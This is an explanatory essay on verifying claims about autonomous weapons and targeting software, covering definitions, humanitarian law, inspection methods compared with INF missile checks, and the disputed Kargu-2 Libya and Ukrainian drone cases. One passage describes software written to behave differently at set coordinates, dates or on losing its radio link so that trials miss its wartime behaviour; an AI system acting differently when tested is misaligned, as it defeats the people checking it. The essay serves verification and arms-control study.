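# Verifying military AI: disputed battlefield claims and the oversight of autonomous weapons

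## What are autonomous weapons, and what would it mean to verify them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and engages targets using sensor data, without further human input. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches an area for radar signals and dives on the source, arguably met that definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces now use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often with a person supervising. It also sees a trend towards looser limits on where militaries use them and against which targets.

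A targeting decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person is supposed to approve each attack. One example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that the US military uses to combine intelligence and propose targets. The weapon that carries out the attack may be an ordinary guided bomb with little or no autonomy. Public debate often treats these systems and autonomous weapons as the same thing.

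In both, the part that matters is mostly software, and someone looking at a burnt-out vehicle can seldom tell whether a machine or a person chose it as a target, which makes verification hard. Verification here means establishing, with evidence that a sceptical outsider can accept, whether a military kept a rule or whether a claim is true. (Engineers use the same word for testing a system against its specification, and lawyers use it for an attacker's duty to check a target.) Oversight is the wider power of legislatures, courts, inspectors, international bodies or the public to find out what a military did and to demand changes. Disputes over who or what chose a target may undermine oversight, but secrecy and weak institutions might do the same damage even if nobody disputed anything. Telling these two explanations apart requires care about what exactly is in dispute.

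### In, on and out of the loop

A commander who wants to destroy an air-defence radar might send a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target. With a human in the loop, an operator studies the drone's camera feed, and the drone dives only when the operator gives the order. With a human on the loop, the drone matches its sensor readings against a stored profile and starts the attack by itself, while the operator watches and has a few seconds to call it off. With a human out of the loop, the operator launches the drone and takes no further part. All three attacks would probably look the same to anyone standing near the radar.

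A drone with a person on the loop is still an autonomous weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts "operator-supervised" systems as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input, even though an operator can override them. The White House has since ordered an update of the directive. If software instead searches satellite images and puts a radar at the top of a list, and an officer approves a missile strike on it, the attack uses decision support but no autonomous weapon.

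Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what "select" means, and people always do some of the selecting. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, uses the Harpy as an example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Its designers and operators decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of their signatures and set how close a match must be. The weapon then chooses which particular emitter in that category to attack.

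Most official definitions now draw the line at that point. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only what an operator has selected, which can be a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), reached much the same position. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, kept a weapon within the definition even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded in September 2026 that a formation the attackers have identified counts as their choice, but a category within which the system picks does not. The CCW is a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and they have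 not yet agreed on binding rules for these weapons.

There is far less agreement on how much control a person must keep. Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control", roughly the standard that a person must understand, judge and be able to stop a use of force. The United States asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its diplomats said in 2016 that they had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the setting. At the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026, Russia's delegate argued that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. There is a reasonable case for some flexibility. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Autonomy in weapons systems* explains that shooting down incoming munitions within set limits of time and space calls for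 much less human judgement than picking targets in a cluttered environment. But flexibility leaves an inspector with no fixed standard to check against.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The ICRC explains in its public guidance that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare. It places three basic duties on an attacker. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to spare civilians and to verify that the target is lawful.

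Lawyers disagree about when anyone can carry out these duties if a machine picks the target. As Sari describes the ICRC's view, only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, so before activating the weapon they must satisfy themselves that every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of its use, will be lawful. Sari objects that the duty to verify has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that a particular object fits that classification. Nobody can do the last part before launch, because the weapon has not yet selected an object. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. If people had to make every legal determination in advance, he argues, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful,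 and the ICRC itself does not claim that.

Sari seems right on the narrow point. The ICRC's practical answer, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), is to reduce the room for error by asking states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike.

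The disagreement also affects what evidence an investigator would need. If the legal assessment ends when the operator activates the weapon, the investigator needs the attack plan and evidence of what the operator knew about the area. If part of the assessment happens afterwards, the investigator also needs to know what the sensors registered and how the software matched this to a target, which only the weapon's own data can show.

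### Five different claims

Suppose the loitering munition hits a civilian lorry instead of a radar, and a newspaper runs a headline blaming an "AI weapon". The newspaper, or the military in its reply, could be making any of at least five separate claims. After-the-fact verification means checking such claims using wreckage, sensor data or records after the attack.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it | Who holds the evidence |
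|---|---|---|
| The weapon can act autonomously | Design documents, code, test results, onboard processors and the functions they control | The manufacturer and the military that bought it; an enemy who captures one intact |
| It was in that mode | The settings and mission log for that flight, and records of the radio link | The force that launched it; sometimes an enemy who recovers the memory or records the signals |
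| A person approved the target | A time-stamped approval that identifies the object or group attacked | The attacking force |
| That person exercised judgement | What the person saw, how long they had, what they could check, how often they refused, and their own testimony | The attacking force and the person |
| The software caused the error | The sensor input, software version and output, plus a test of whether a correct output would have changed the result | The manufacturer for the code, the attacking force for the logs, the enemy for any jamming or decoys |

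The first claim is the easiest to check before a war. A state ought to collect much of the evidence in its weapons review, the legal examination of a new weapon that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the protocol's parties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed that outside inspectors look for AI chips and trace which subsystems they control. It has also proposed that inspectors examine only the software that governs the use of force, to confirm that no AI can command it. CSET says these methods need more research. Not all autonomous weapons rely on AI, as the Turkish news site Anews notes, so an inspector who found no AI could still be looking at an autonomous weapon.

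What a weapon can do is also weak evidence of how it is used. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security judges that they can carry out a whole mission on their own. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final call on each engagement, which puts a person in the loop. The UN group chose to define autonomous weapons by what they can do, whatever their designers intended. That is sensible for a treaty, since intentions are hard to inspect, but proving that a weapon meets the definition doesn't show how a soldier used it on a given day.

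Evidence about a weapon's mode is easy to misread, especially when a drone has lost its radio link, because a person may have picked the target beforehand. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target after the connection dropped, but an operator had already flown the weapon there and chosen the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, though the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. The same ambiguity affects the argument over whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones acted autonomously in Libya, which their maker disputes.

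Even if a human approved a strike, the main question is what they approved. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether the original approval still covers these targets, and an approval log with one entry for "tank formation" would not settle it.

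It is harder still to verify whether the person exercised judgement, and a log of button presses provides very little evidence of it. In 2019 General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship. A satellite detected the vessel, machines relayed the data to aircraft and command posts, and the only human decision came when a destroyer received the task of firing. Having a person in the loop at that point does not establish that they could have noticed a mistake made three steps earlier. Sari's four-part duty suggests asking what information they had, whether they could test its reliability, and whether they could tell that this was the right ship. The Pentagon requires that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain the technology and data in its weapons, but that requirement gives no access to outsiders.

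The last thing to verify is what caused a failure. The Pentagon's definition of failure lists coding errors alongside human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, lost communications, cyber-attack, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations. An autonomous weapon can therefore hit the wrong thing while its software works as designed. If decision-support software gives a bad recommendation that a careful officer would have caught, whether the software or the officer caused the error is partly a matter of definition. People have asked this kind of question about the strike on a school at Minab, in Iran. Governments are guarding evidence that would help to answer it. In September 2026, for example, Türkiye put on record that the UN group's text should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

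### Who gains from a wrong account

The parties that make these claims can have reasons to overstate or understate a weapon's autonomy. The evidence is strongest for manufacturers. Just Security observes that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, even when those terms are less clear to the soldiers who use the products. A company might emphasize autonomy to a buyer worried about jamming and human control to a buyer worried about legal risk. After a controversial attack, it has an obvious reason to play down autonomy.

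Everyone else's motives have to be inferred from their position, but the inferences are fairly safe. An armed force that overstates its weapons' autonomy looks more advanced, may frighten its opponent, and can blame a machine instead of its officers for a bad strike. If it understates their autonomy, it avoids legal and political trouble and keeps its methods secret. Its enemy may overstate their autonomy to make it look reckless, or keep quiet about a captured weapon to avoid revealing what it has learned. Ukrainian intelligence serves a party to the war, so it could gain from overstating when it describes Russia's V2U drone as autonomous. But it may well be right, and it has probably had better access to the wreckage than anyone else outside Russia.

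Journalists and UN investigators have incentives that can distort their reports, even though they are not fighting the war. A first killing by a "killer robot" is a much bigger story than a drone strike with an operator, which encourages reporters to overstate autonomy, while their dependence on military briefings encourages them to understate it. UN investigators draw attention to a neglected danger if they report autonomy, but risk a public fight with a government or a manufacturer if they cannot prove it. They may therefore prefer wording so cautious that readers can interpret it as they like.

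Legislators who want restrictions have a reason to believe the alarming version of an attack, while those who voted for the weapon have a reason to believe the reassuring one. Unlike reporters, many legislatures can summon officials and withhold money. But the military they are questioning initially holds most of the records they would need, especially those on what a person approved and why.

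## Why is autonomy harder to inspect than warheads or missiles?

In most arms inspections, a state declares how many missiles, factories or kilograms of uranium it has and where it keeps them, and inspectors check the declaration against what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the agency's methods, which include accounting for nuclear material as it moves through a plant, visits, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. Inspection is easier because weapons material is scarce and its physical properties show its purpose. Civilian power needs only low-enriched uranium while weapons need highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can measure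 the enrichment level, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains.

### How inspectors told two hidden missiles apart

Inspectors faced a harder problem under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to the SS-25, which the treaty allowed because its range was 10,500 kilometres. But the SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* recounts that the solution was to distinguish the missiles by their patterns of fast neutrons, which differed because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one.

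The Soviet and US governments set out the procedure in December 1989 in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (text from the Federation of American Scientists). To set a benchmark, the Soviet side presented nine missile canisters of each type and the Americans picked two of each. Together they recorded neutron readings at 57 points on a half-metre grid beneath each chosen canister, and at more points along its top and side. The Americans then had one canister of each type opened to confirm its contents. At later inspections, the Americans measured up to ten of the same points underneath and up to four on top. If every reading came within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister per site to open, whatever the readings.

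The Soviet side also needed to trust the detector. The Americans brought in three detectors. The Soviet side bought one and had thirty days to decide whether to permit the model. It could partly dismantle the other two while the Americans watched. Inspectors could not take a device to a site if it could do anything unconnected with the treaty.

This worked because the banned missiles left physical evidence that was hard to fake, and both sides had agreed in advance how to interpret it. The findings also stayed valid for a while, because replacing an SS-25 with an SS-20 would have meant moving a very large object at the risk of a short-notice inspection. Each country used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years. American inspectors also permanently watched the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory, where they could look inside every railcar at least 14 metres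 long.

### The same drone with different software

Suppose a treaty banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely piloted drones. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann points out that the same physical system could serve as either, with only the control software differing. Inspectors could count every drone on a base and still not know how many broke the rule. In some weapons, the difference may be just a setting. The Phalanx gun, which defends American ships against incoming missiles, has an automatic mode, and the gun is the same whichever mode the crew selects.

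A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and attachment points under the wings are visible. Altmann would prefer such a ban, but about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he accepts that these countries will not give them up.

Even if inspectors read the control program and found no autonomous attack function, the military could upload a version with one soon after they left. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, considered verification adequate if it exposed a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A missile force takes years to rebuild, whereas an army might update a whole fleet of drones in days.

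*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), the CSET study behind the chip and software inspections described earlier, proposes two ways to check that software stays unchanged after an inspection. Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the approved code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. This would deter some cheating, but the hashes would still match if someone had loaded other software between visits and then restored the original. Inspectors could also attach a sensor to the weapon that records the faint radiation its electronics emit as the code runs, and look for deviations. This is the closest thing to a neutron detector that anyone has proposed for software, but it is hard to imagine an army going to war with a monitoring device attached to its drones.

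Inspectors also can't rely on controlling scarce materials. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, observes that most of the technology in uncrewed weapons comes from civilian development and that its spread is very difficult to track. Looking for specialised AI chips may not solve this problem. Mittelsteadt expects large autonomous vehicles to need them for speed, but he concedes that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. Even if an inspector finds a specialised chip in a drone, it might only be there to help with navigation.

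In *Dual Use Deception*, political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. They argue that when the uses are hard to distinguish, states need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to verify a limit. Autonomy seems to be an extreme case, since the permitted and forbidden versions can both be military and can share every physical part.

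### Reading the code and testing the network

More intrusive inspection would presumably mean reading the software. An inspector who sees only part of it cannot rule out that the rest contains a program that controls the weapon, and few militaries would show all of it. Much of what they did show might be unintelligible. Machine learning adjusts a program until it performs well, whether or not a human can follow the result, and Mittelsteadt thinks even the best engineers cannot decipher some of this software.

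His plan to inspect only the software that governs the use of force is meant to avoid both difficulties. Designers would divide a weapon into "quarantine zones", closed to inspectors, and "verification zones", open to them. The part that releases the weapon would sit in a verification zone, behind a checkpoint that accepts commands only from approved sources. Inspectors would trace where a command to fire could originate, without needing to understand the neural network. If the command could come from a quarantine zone, they would have to assume that an AI might send it. The weapon would pass if the command could come only from an operator's console.

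Dividing up a system this way is a good idea for a weapon designed for it, but Mittelsteadt admits that current systems are often too interconnected. He also allows for a checkpoint that lets an AI send target coordinates but blocks its command to fire. Inspectors could then confirm that a person has to press the button, but they couldn't tell whether that person does more than accept the machine's choice.

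An inspector can test an autonomous weapon by watching what it does, without reading its software. But its behaviour depends on what its sensors register, and nobody can test every possible input. A greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number about 24,000 digits long. Almost all of these would be visual noise, but those that could occur on a battlefield are still far too many to test.

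Sampling helps only if test conditions resemble those of war. If a drone waits for a human command in all of 1,000 independent trials, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence that it would attack unprompted in less than about 0.3% of similar cases. But a state that wanted to cheat could write software that behaves differently at certain coordinates, after a certain date or when the drone loses its radio link. No number of trials at a test range would then reveal the wartime behaviour. Alwardt, who considers staged demonstrations as a way to assess weapons, warns of "a very high potential for deception".

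Interpretability research, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its components do, might eventually help. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think it is not mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept. They contrast this with nuclear verification, where trained experts can independently check physical measurements against objective standards. Their position paper, from a US national laboratory, gives a judgement about the field that is not based on testing a weapon. Still, experts working for rival governments would have to agree on the evidence, which is harder than convincing the engineers who built the network.

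Even if inspectors could perfectly interpret a neural network, they would still have to establish that it was the one a military used the following month, and that no other code bypassed it. An autonomous weapon also does not need a neural network. The Harpy, for example, relies on a stored library of radar signatures.

### How much an inspector would learn

An inspector who read the Harpy's library of radar signals would also learn which radars it attacks and which it ignores. The inspector's own side could use that to disguise its radars or build better decoys. Inspecting software that recognises tanks would create the same risk for the army that owns it.

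*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this kind of problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general. An agreement must expose cheating without making the inspected state much easier to defeat, and sometimes no level of access achieves both. The paper argues that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are rare, because a state could always prove its honesty by granting enough access.

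They put this into a model of two states, one of which may secretly arm. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that foreign intelligence detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. W is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheat can lose, weighted by the chance of exposure, and the right side is what it stands to gain, minus the cost. Letting inspectors in raises the chance of detection, but it can also worsen the inspected state's prospects in a war.

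Autonomy is a poor candidate for arms control in this model. Adding an attack mode to a drone that already has the sensors may cost little, making k low, and foreign intelligence has little to observe, so τ is low too. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone finds out once a state has succeeded in arming, which is why λ appears inside the brackets on the left. That assumption is reasonable for a fleet of bombers, but a hidden software mode could stay secret until a war starts, or even afterwards, and the chance of punishment would then be closer to τ alone.

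The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly strong, though it concerns other weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

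The INF neutron readings were an exception because they disclosed so little. The negotiators also required imaging equipment for missiles leaving the American plant at Magna, Utah, to be designed so that inspectors could not image any part of a missile that the parties had excluded. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls this property "filterability", meaning that inspectors can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected side can check what they collected. Daley is writing about monitoring AI data centres, and he regards it as conjecture whether filterability could work there against a determined state. He adds that better analytical tools can help detect violations but can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Target-recognition software looks like a harder case than a data centre, because the code that would show whether the weapon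 picks its own targets may be the code an enemy would want to read.

### "Currently technically unverifiable"

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It also recommended, as Altmann notes, that the government look for technical ways to verify future agreements.

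Researchers have since produced many proposals, but most address a different problem. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses AI: security features inside chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power consumption, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider only computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so a drone with one small processor is well outside their scope. They also say many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. The methods that depend on people might work for autonomous weapons, since people have to write, install and train with an autonomous mode, and some of them might disclose it.

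Another proposal is to physically inspect arms factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of this as high within two to four years, but expects political will and the loss of privacy to be large barriers. However, the proposal is meant for especially powerful new weapons, such as novel weapons of mass destruction, and an ordinary drone factory would look the same whatever software its drones later ran. More thorough audits are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale of assurance for AI auditing. The top level is meant to catch active deception through short-notice visits and destructive testing of hardware, but the researchers who devised the scale considered its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

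So the commission still seems right about inspecting a small weapon in advance. Altmann, who supports a ban, agrees that confirming beforehand that a drone cannot attack autonomously is "virtually impossible". He proposes instead to use secure records of each attack to check afterwards whether a human was in control.

But calling something unverifiable is partly a political judgement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and Daley points out that no instrument had produced either one. Altmann recalls that officials have sometimes cited verification problems as a pretext when they didn't want to oppose arms control openly. Good verification also doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. New START, which limited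 American and Russian nuclear warheads, provided for regular on-site inspections, and it expired in February 2026.

### What inspectors can still count

Some features of an uncrewed weapon remain visible from outside. Alwardt suggests that inspectors could assess speed, range, payload and size. He also suggests that states could agree limits on where and how they deploy such weapons, such as restrictions in cities. Altmann proposes that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, as European states have done for tanks, and accept visits to bases and observers at military exercises. A cap on the number of armed drones above a given range or payload would limit the damage they could do, whether a person or software selected the targets.

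Such a cap is a sensible answer to the claim that software has made all arms control impossible, but it would restrict drones with human operators just as much as autonomous ones. The countries that already depend on armed drones would therefore have reason to resist it. It would also miss many small weapons. Alwardt notes that payload used to be a reliable sign of military purpose, but civilian drones now carry heavy loads too. Rules about deployment have no proven inspection method yet, although outsiders are more likely to notice a drone over a city than a change in its settings.

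It might also help to count operators. If a swarm splits into more independent groups than the available crews could plausibly control, or reacts faster than a person could, Altmann would treat that as grounds for demanding the attack records.

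## How well have claims of autonomous attacks stood up?

The best-known claim that a drone picked its own human targets comes from the civil war in Libya and concerns the Kargu-2, a loitering munition from the Turkish state-owned company STM. One soldier can carry the seven-kilogram quadcopter, which has a range of about ten kilometres and can fly for half an hour. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo for the Security Council, gave it a few sentences in a 548-page report. Many people have since cited that passage as the first time a robot decided to attack someone, but the Panel did not claim that.

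### What the Panel published

In spring 2020 the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

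Tripoli also had Bayraktar TB2s, larger Turkish drones with remote pilots, and because the Panel wrote "or", its sentence would still be true if those had done all the hunting. The word "find" implies that the drone looked for a target itself and did not just finish its dive on one that an operator had chosen. The Panel published nothing to show that a Kargu-2 had searched for its own target.

A single footnote gives the sources for the whole passage on how the war turned: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. An outsider therefore can't tell which of them, if any, mentioned autonomy. An annex adds a one-page infographic about the drone. Trimble, in *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, reported that the claim rested on one confidential source, but he seems to have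 mistakenly used the footnote to a later sentence about the jamming of Haftar's drones.

The Panel also did not describe a particular attack or give a place, unit or number of dead. Journalists usually date the attack to March 2020, apparently because Tripoli announced its offensive on 27 March. In its list of embargo violations, the Panel dates its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May. Soldiers may well have used the drone before the Panel learned of it, but no known strike dates from March.

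The Panel was far more precise elsewhere in the report. For an air strike on a military academy in Tripoli in January 2020, it gave the date and death toll, and reproduced a Libyan defence ministry analysis that identified the weapon from fragments as a Chinese-made Blue Arrow 7 missile. To show that the cargo ship Bana had carried arms from Turkey to Tripoli, it combined gaps in the ship's tracking signal with a fuel receipt and the testimony of three crew members. After explosions killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir, it admitted that its images were too coarse to identify the weapon. It offered no comparable reasoning about how anyone controlled a Kargu-2.

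The Panel's mandate probably explains the difference. The embargo covered weapons whether or not they were autonomous, so the Panel only needed to establish that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya. The evidence for that is decent. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions remnants of a Kargu-2, and anonymous Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) confirmed that forces in Libya had used the drones several times.

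The Panel had little power to find out more. It complained that Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates had either ignored its questions about arms supplies or answered without detail. This supports the view that secrecy is what hinders verification. Before the dispute over autonomy began, a government that might hold the drones' mission records had already withheld much simpler information from a body acting for the Security Council.

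### How the press turned it into a first killing

Hardly anyone noticed the passage until late May 2021, when Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. On 29 May, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) called the incident, "if confirmed", probably the first known case of a weapon based on machine learning being used to kill. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) was similarly careful. A Business Insider headline dropped this caution and described a "rogue killer drone" hunting a human target without instructions. The Panel's text does not support "rogue", since it described weapons that somebody had programmed to attack.

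Most outlets included a "may" somewhere in their coverage, and the mistakes were in other details. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces one of the most sceptical articles, by James Vincent in The Verge, as teaching material for the ICRC's online casebook. Vincent pointed out that the Panel had not said outright that autonomous robots killed anyone, but he also wrote that Haftar's forces had suffered "significant casualties" from the drone attacks. The Panel's report used that phrase for Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

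Specialists also added details. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, summarised the report as describing Kargu-2 strikes on "a column" of retreating troops. That summary drops the report's "or" and turns a general remark about several weeks of fighting into something like a single incident. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published by the French site Theatrum Belli, opened by saying that, according to the UN, an autonomous drone had killed someone on 27 March.

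Kallenborn was more restrained than much of the coverage he prompted. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said that the drone could attack people autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had, though he thought the Panel had "heavily" implied it. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war studies at King's College London, was less convinced. He pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also being fired in the battle, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon. According to Connecticut Public (2021), he also said the Panel had not made clear whether the drone was in autonomous or manual mode. McDonald seems to have the better reading, because an implication from unnamed sources, in a passage about something else, is weak evidence for a historic first.

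Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether an autonomous attack by the Kargu-2 would have been a first. Several armies had already used loitering munitions, and some manufacturers had long claimed theirs could act autonomously. The Harpy is an obvious example, although it homes in on radars, while the Kargu-2's maker advertises its weapon for use against people.

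Some later accounts omit the earlier hedges. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites the Panel for "one of the first documented cases" of autonomous weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control, and gives the year as 2021 instead of 2020. By contrast, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) states only that forces deployed the Kargu-2 in Libya, which is about all the evidence supports.

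Some lawyers think the drone's ability to comply with the laws of war matters more than whether it was the first to kill autonomously. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, asks whether it could distinguish fighters from civilians and would spare anyone who was wounded or surrendering. The risk to wounded or surrendering soldiers is a serious concern if the drone was chasing retreating troops. Nasu suggests that image recognition might detect a soldier dropping a rifle but could easily fail to detect that a soldier was unconscious. In his view, a commander can meet many of the legal duties in advance by sending the drone only where civilians are unlikely to be.

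He is right that the law attaches no special importance to being first, but his own test depends on the same missing evidence. If an operator was watching the camera feed, they could have noticed a surrender and called off the attack. If nobody was watching, the software had to do both, and an investigator would need to know what it could recognise.

### What Turkey and the manufacturer replied

Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industries agency, rejected the allegation. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never engaged a target they had not fully identified. He conceded that Turkey had the technology to field such a capability. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time beforehand. The EurAsian Times,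 repeating an interview from Nikkei Asia, quoted him as saying that the drone uses autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart.

Al-Monitor's military sources likewise said that operators on the ground had decided on each strike. But they said the drones flew to the target area autonomously, while Demir said that humans controlled navigation too. He may only have meant that someone was supervising the flight. All of these people had an interest in saying that humans decided on the strikes, so their agreement adds little evidence that humans did.

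The denials have two other gaps. First, Demir described the Turkish armed forces' procedure, whereas the Panel was describing an offensive by Tripoli's forces. If Libyans were launching the drones, we can't infer what they did from a Turkish rule about final orders. Second, a chief executive can speak with authority about what his product does, but is unlikely to know how a particular crew set it up in the field.

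STM's position is unclear even on what the Kargu-2 can do. The company advertised machine-learning algorithms that let the drone respond to targets including a "vehicle, person etc." The Standard's *Robot wars may have started* reported that STM said the drone could select targets autonomously. But Güleryüz said "we are not there yet", and Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* took the denial to cover capability as well as use. STM's promotional videos have shown an operator choosing the target and the drone carrying out only the final dive.

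The Libyan record gives reasonable support to one of the five claims people make about an "AI weapon": that the Kargu-2 can act autonomously. Even this support comes mostly from STM's marketing and Demir's concession, not from an independent test. The claim that it was in autonomous mode rests on the Panel's unsupported sentence, and the claim that a person approved the targets rests on the word of Turkish officials and STM. No public evidence shows how carefully any operator judged a target, and the Panel did not allege that software had caused a mistaken attack.

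### Claims from the war in Ukraine

Ukraine should be a better place to look for evidence. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, according to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), and they lose so many that each can study the other's wreckage. The claims are also more specific than the one from Libya, but most come from a company or one of the armies.

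In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had found and attacked Russian targets without an operator, on a small scale. If so, the Scout was working as an autonomous weapon. This is a stronger claim than the Panel's because the maker was describing actual use. But it rests on the word of a company that was selling the drone and would normally have learned about its use from the soldiers flying it. Confirming the claim would require the settings and flight log for one identified strike, ideally with the video.

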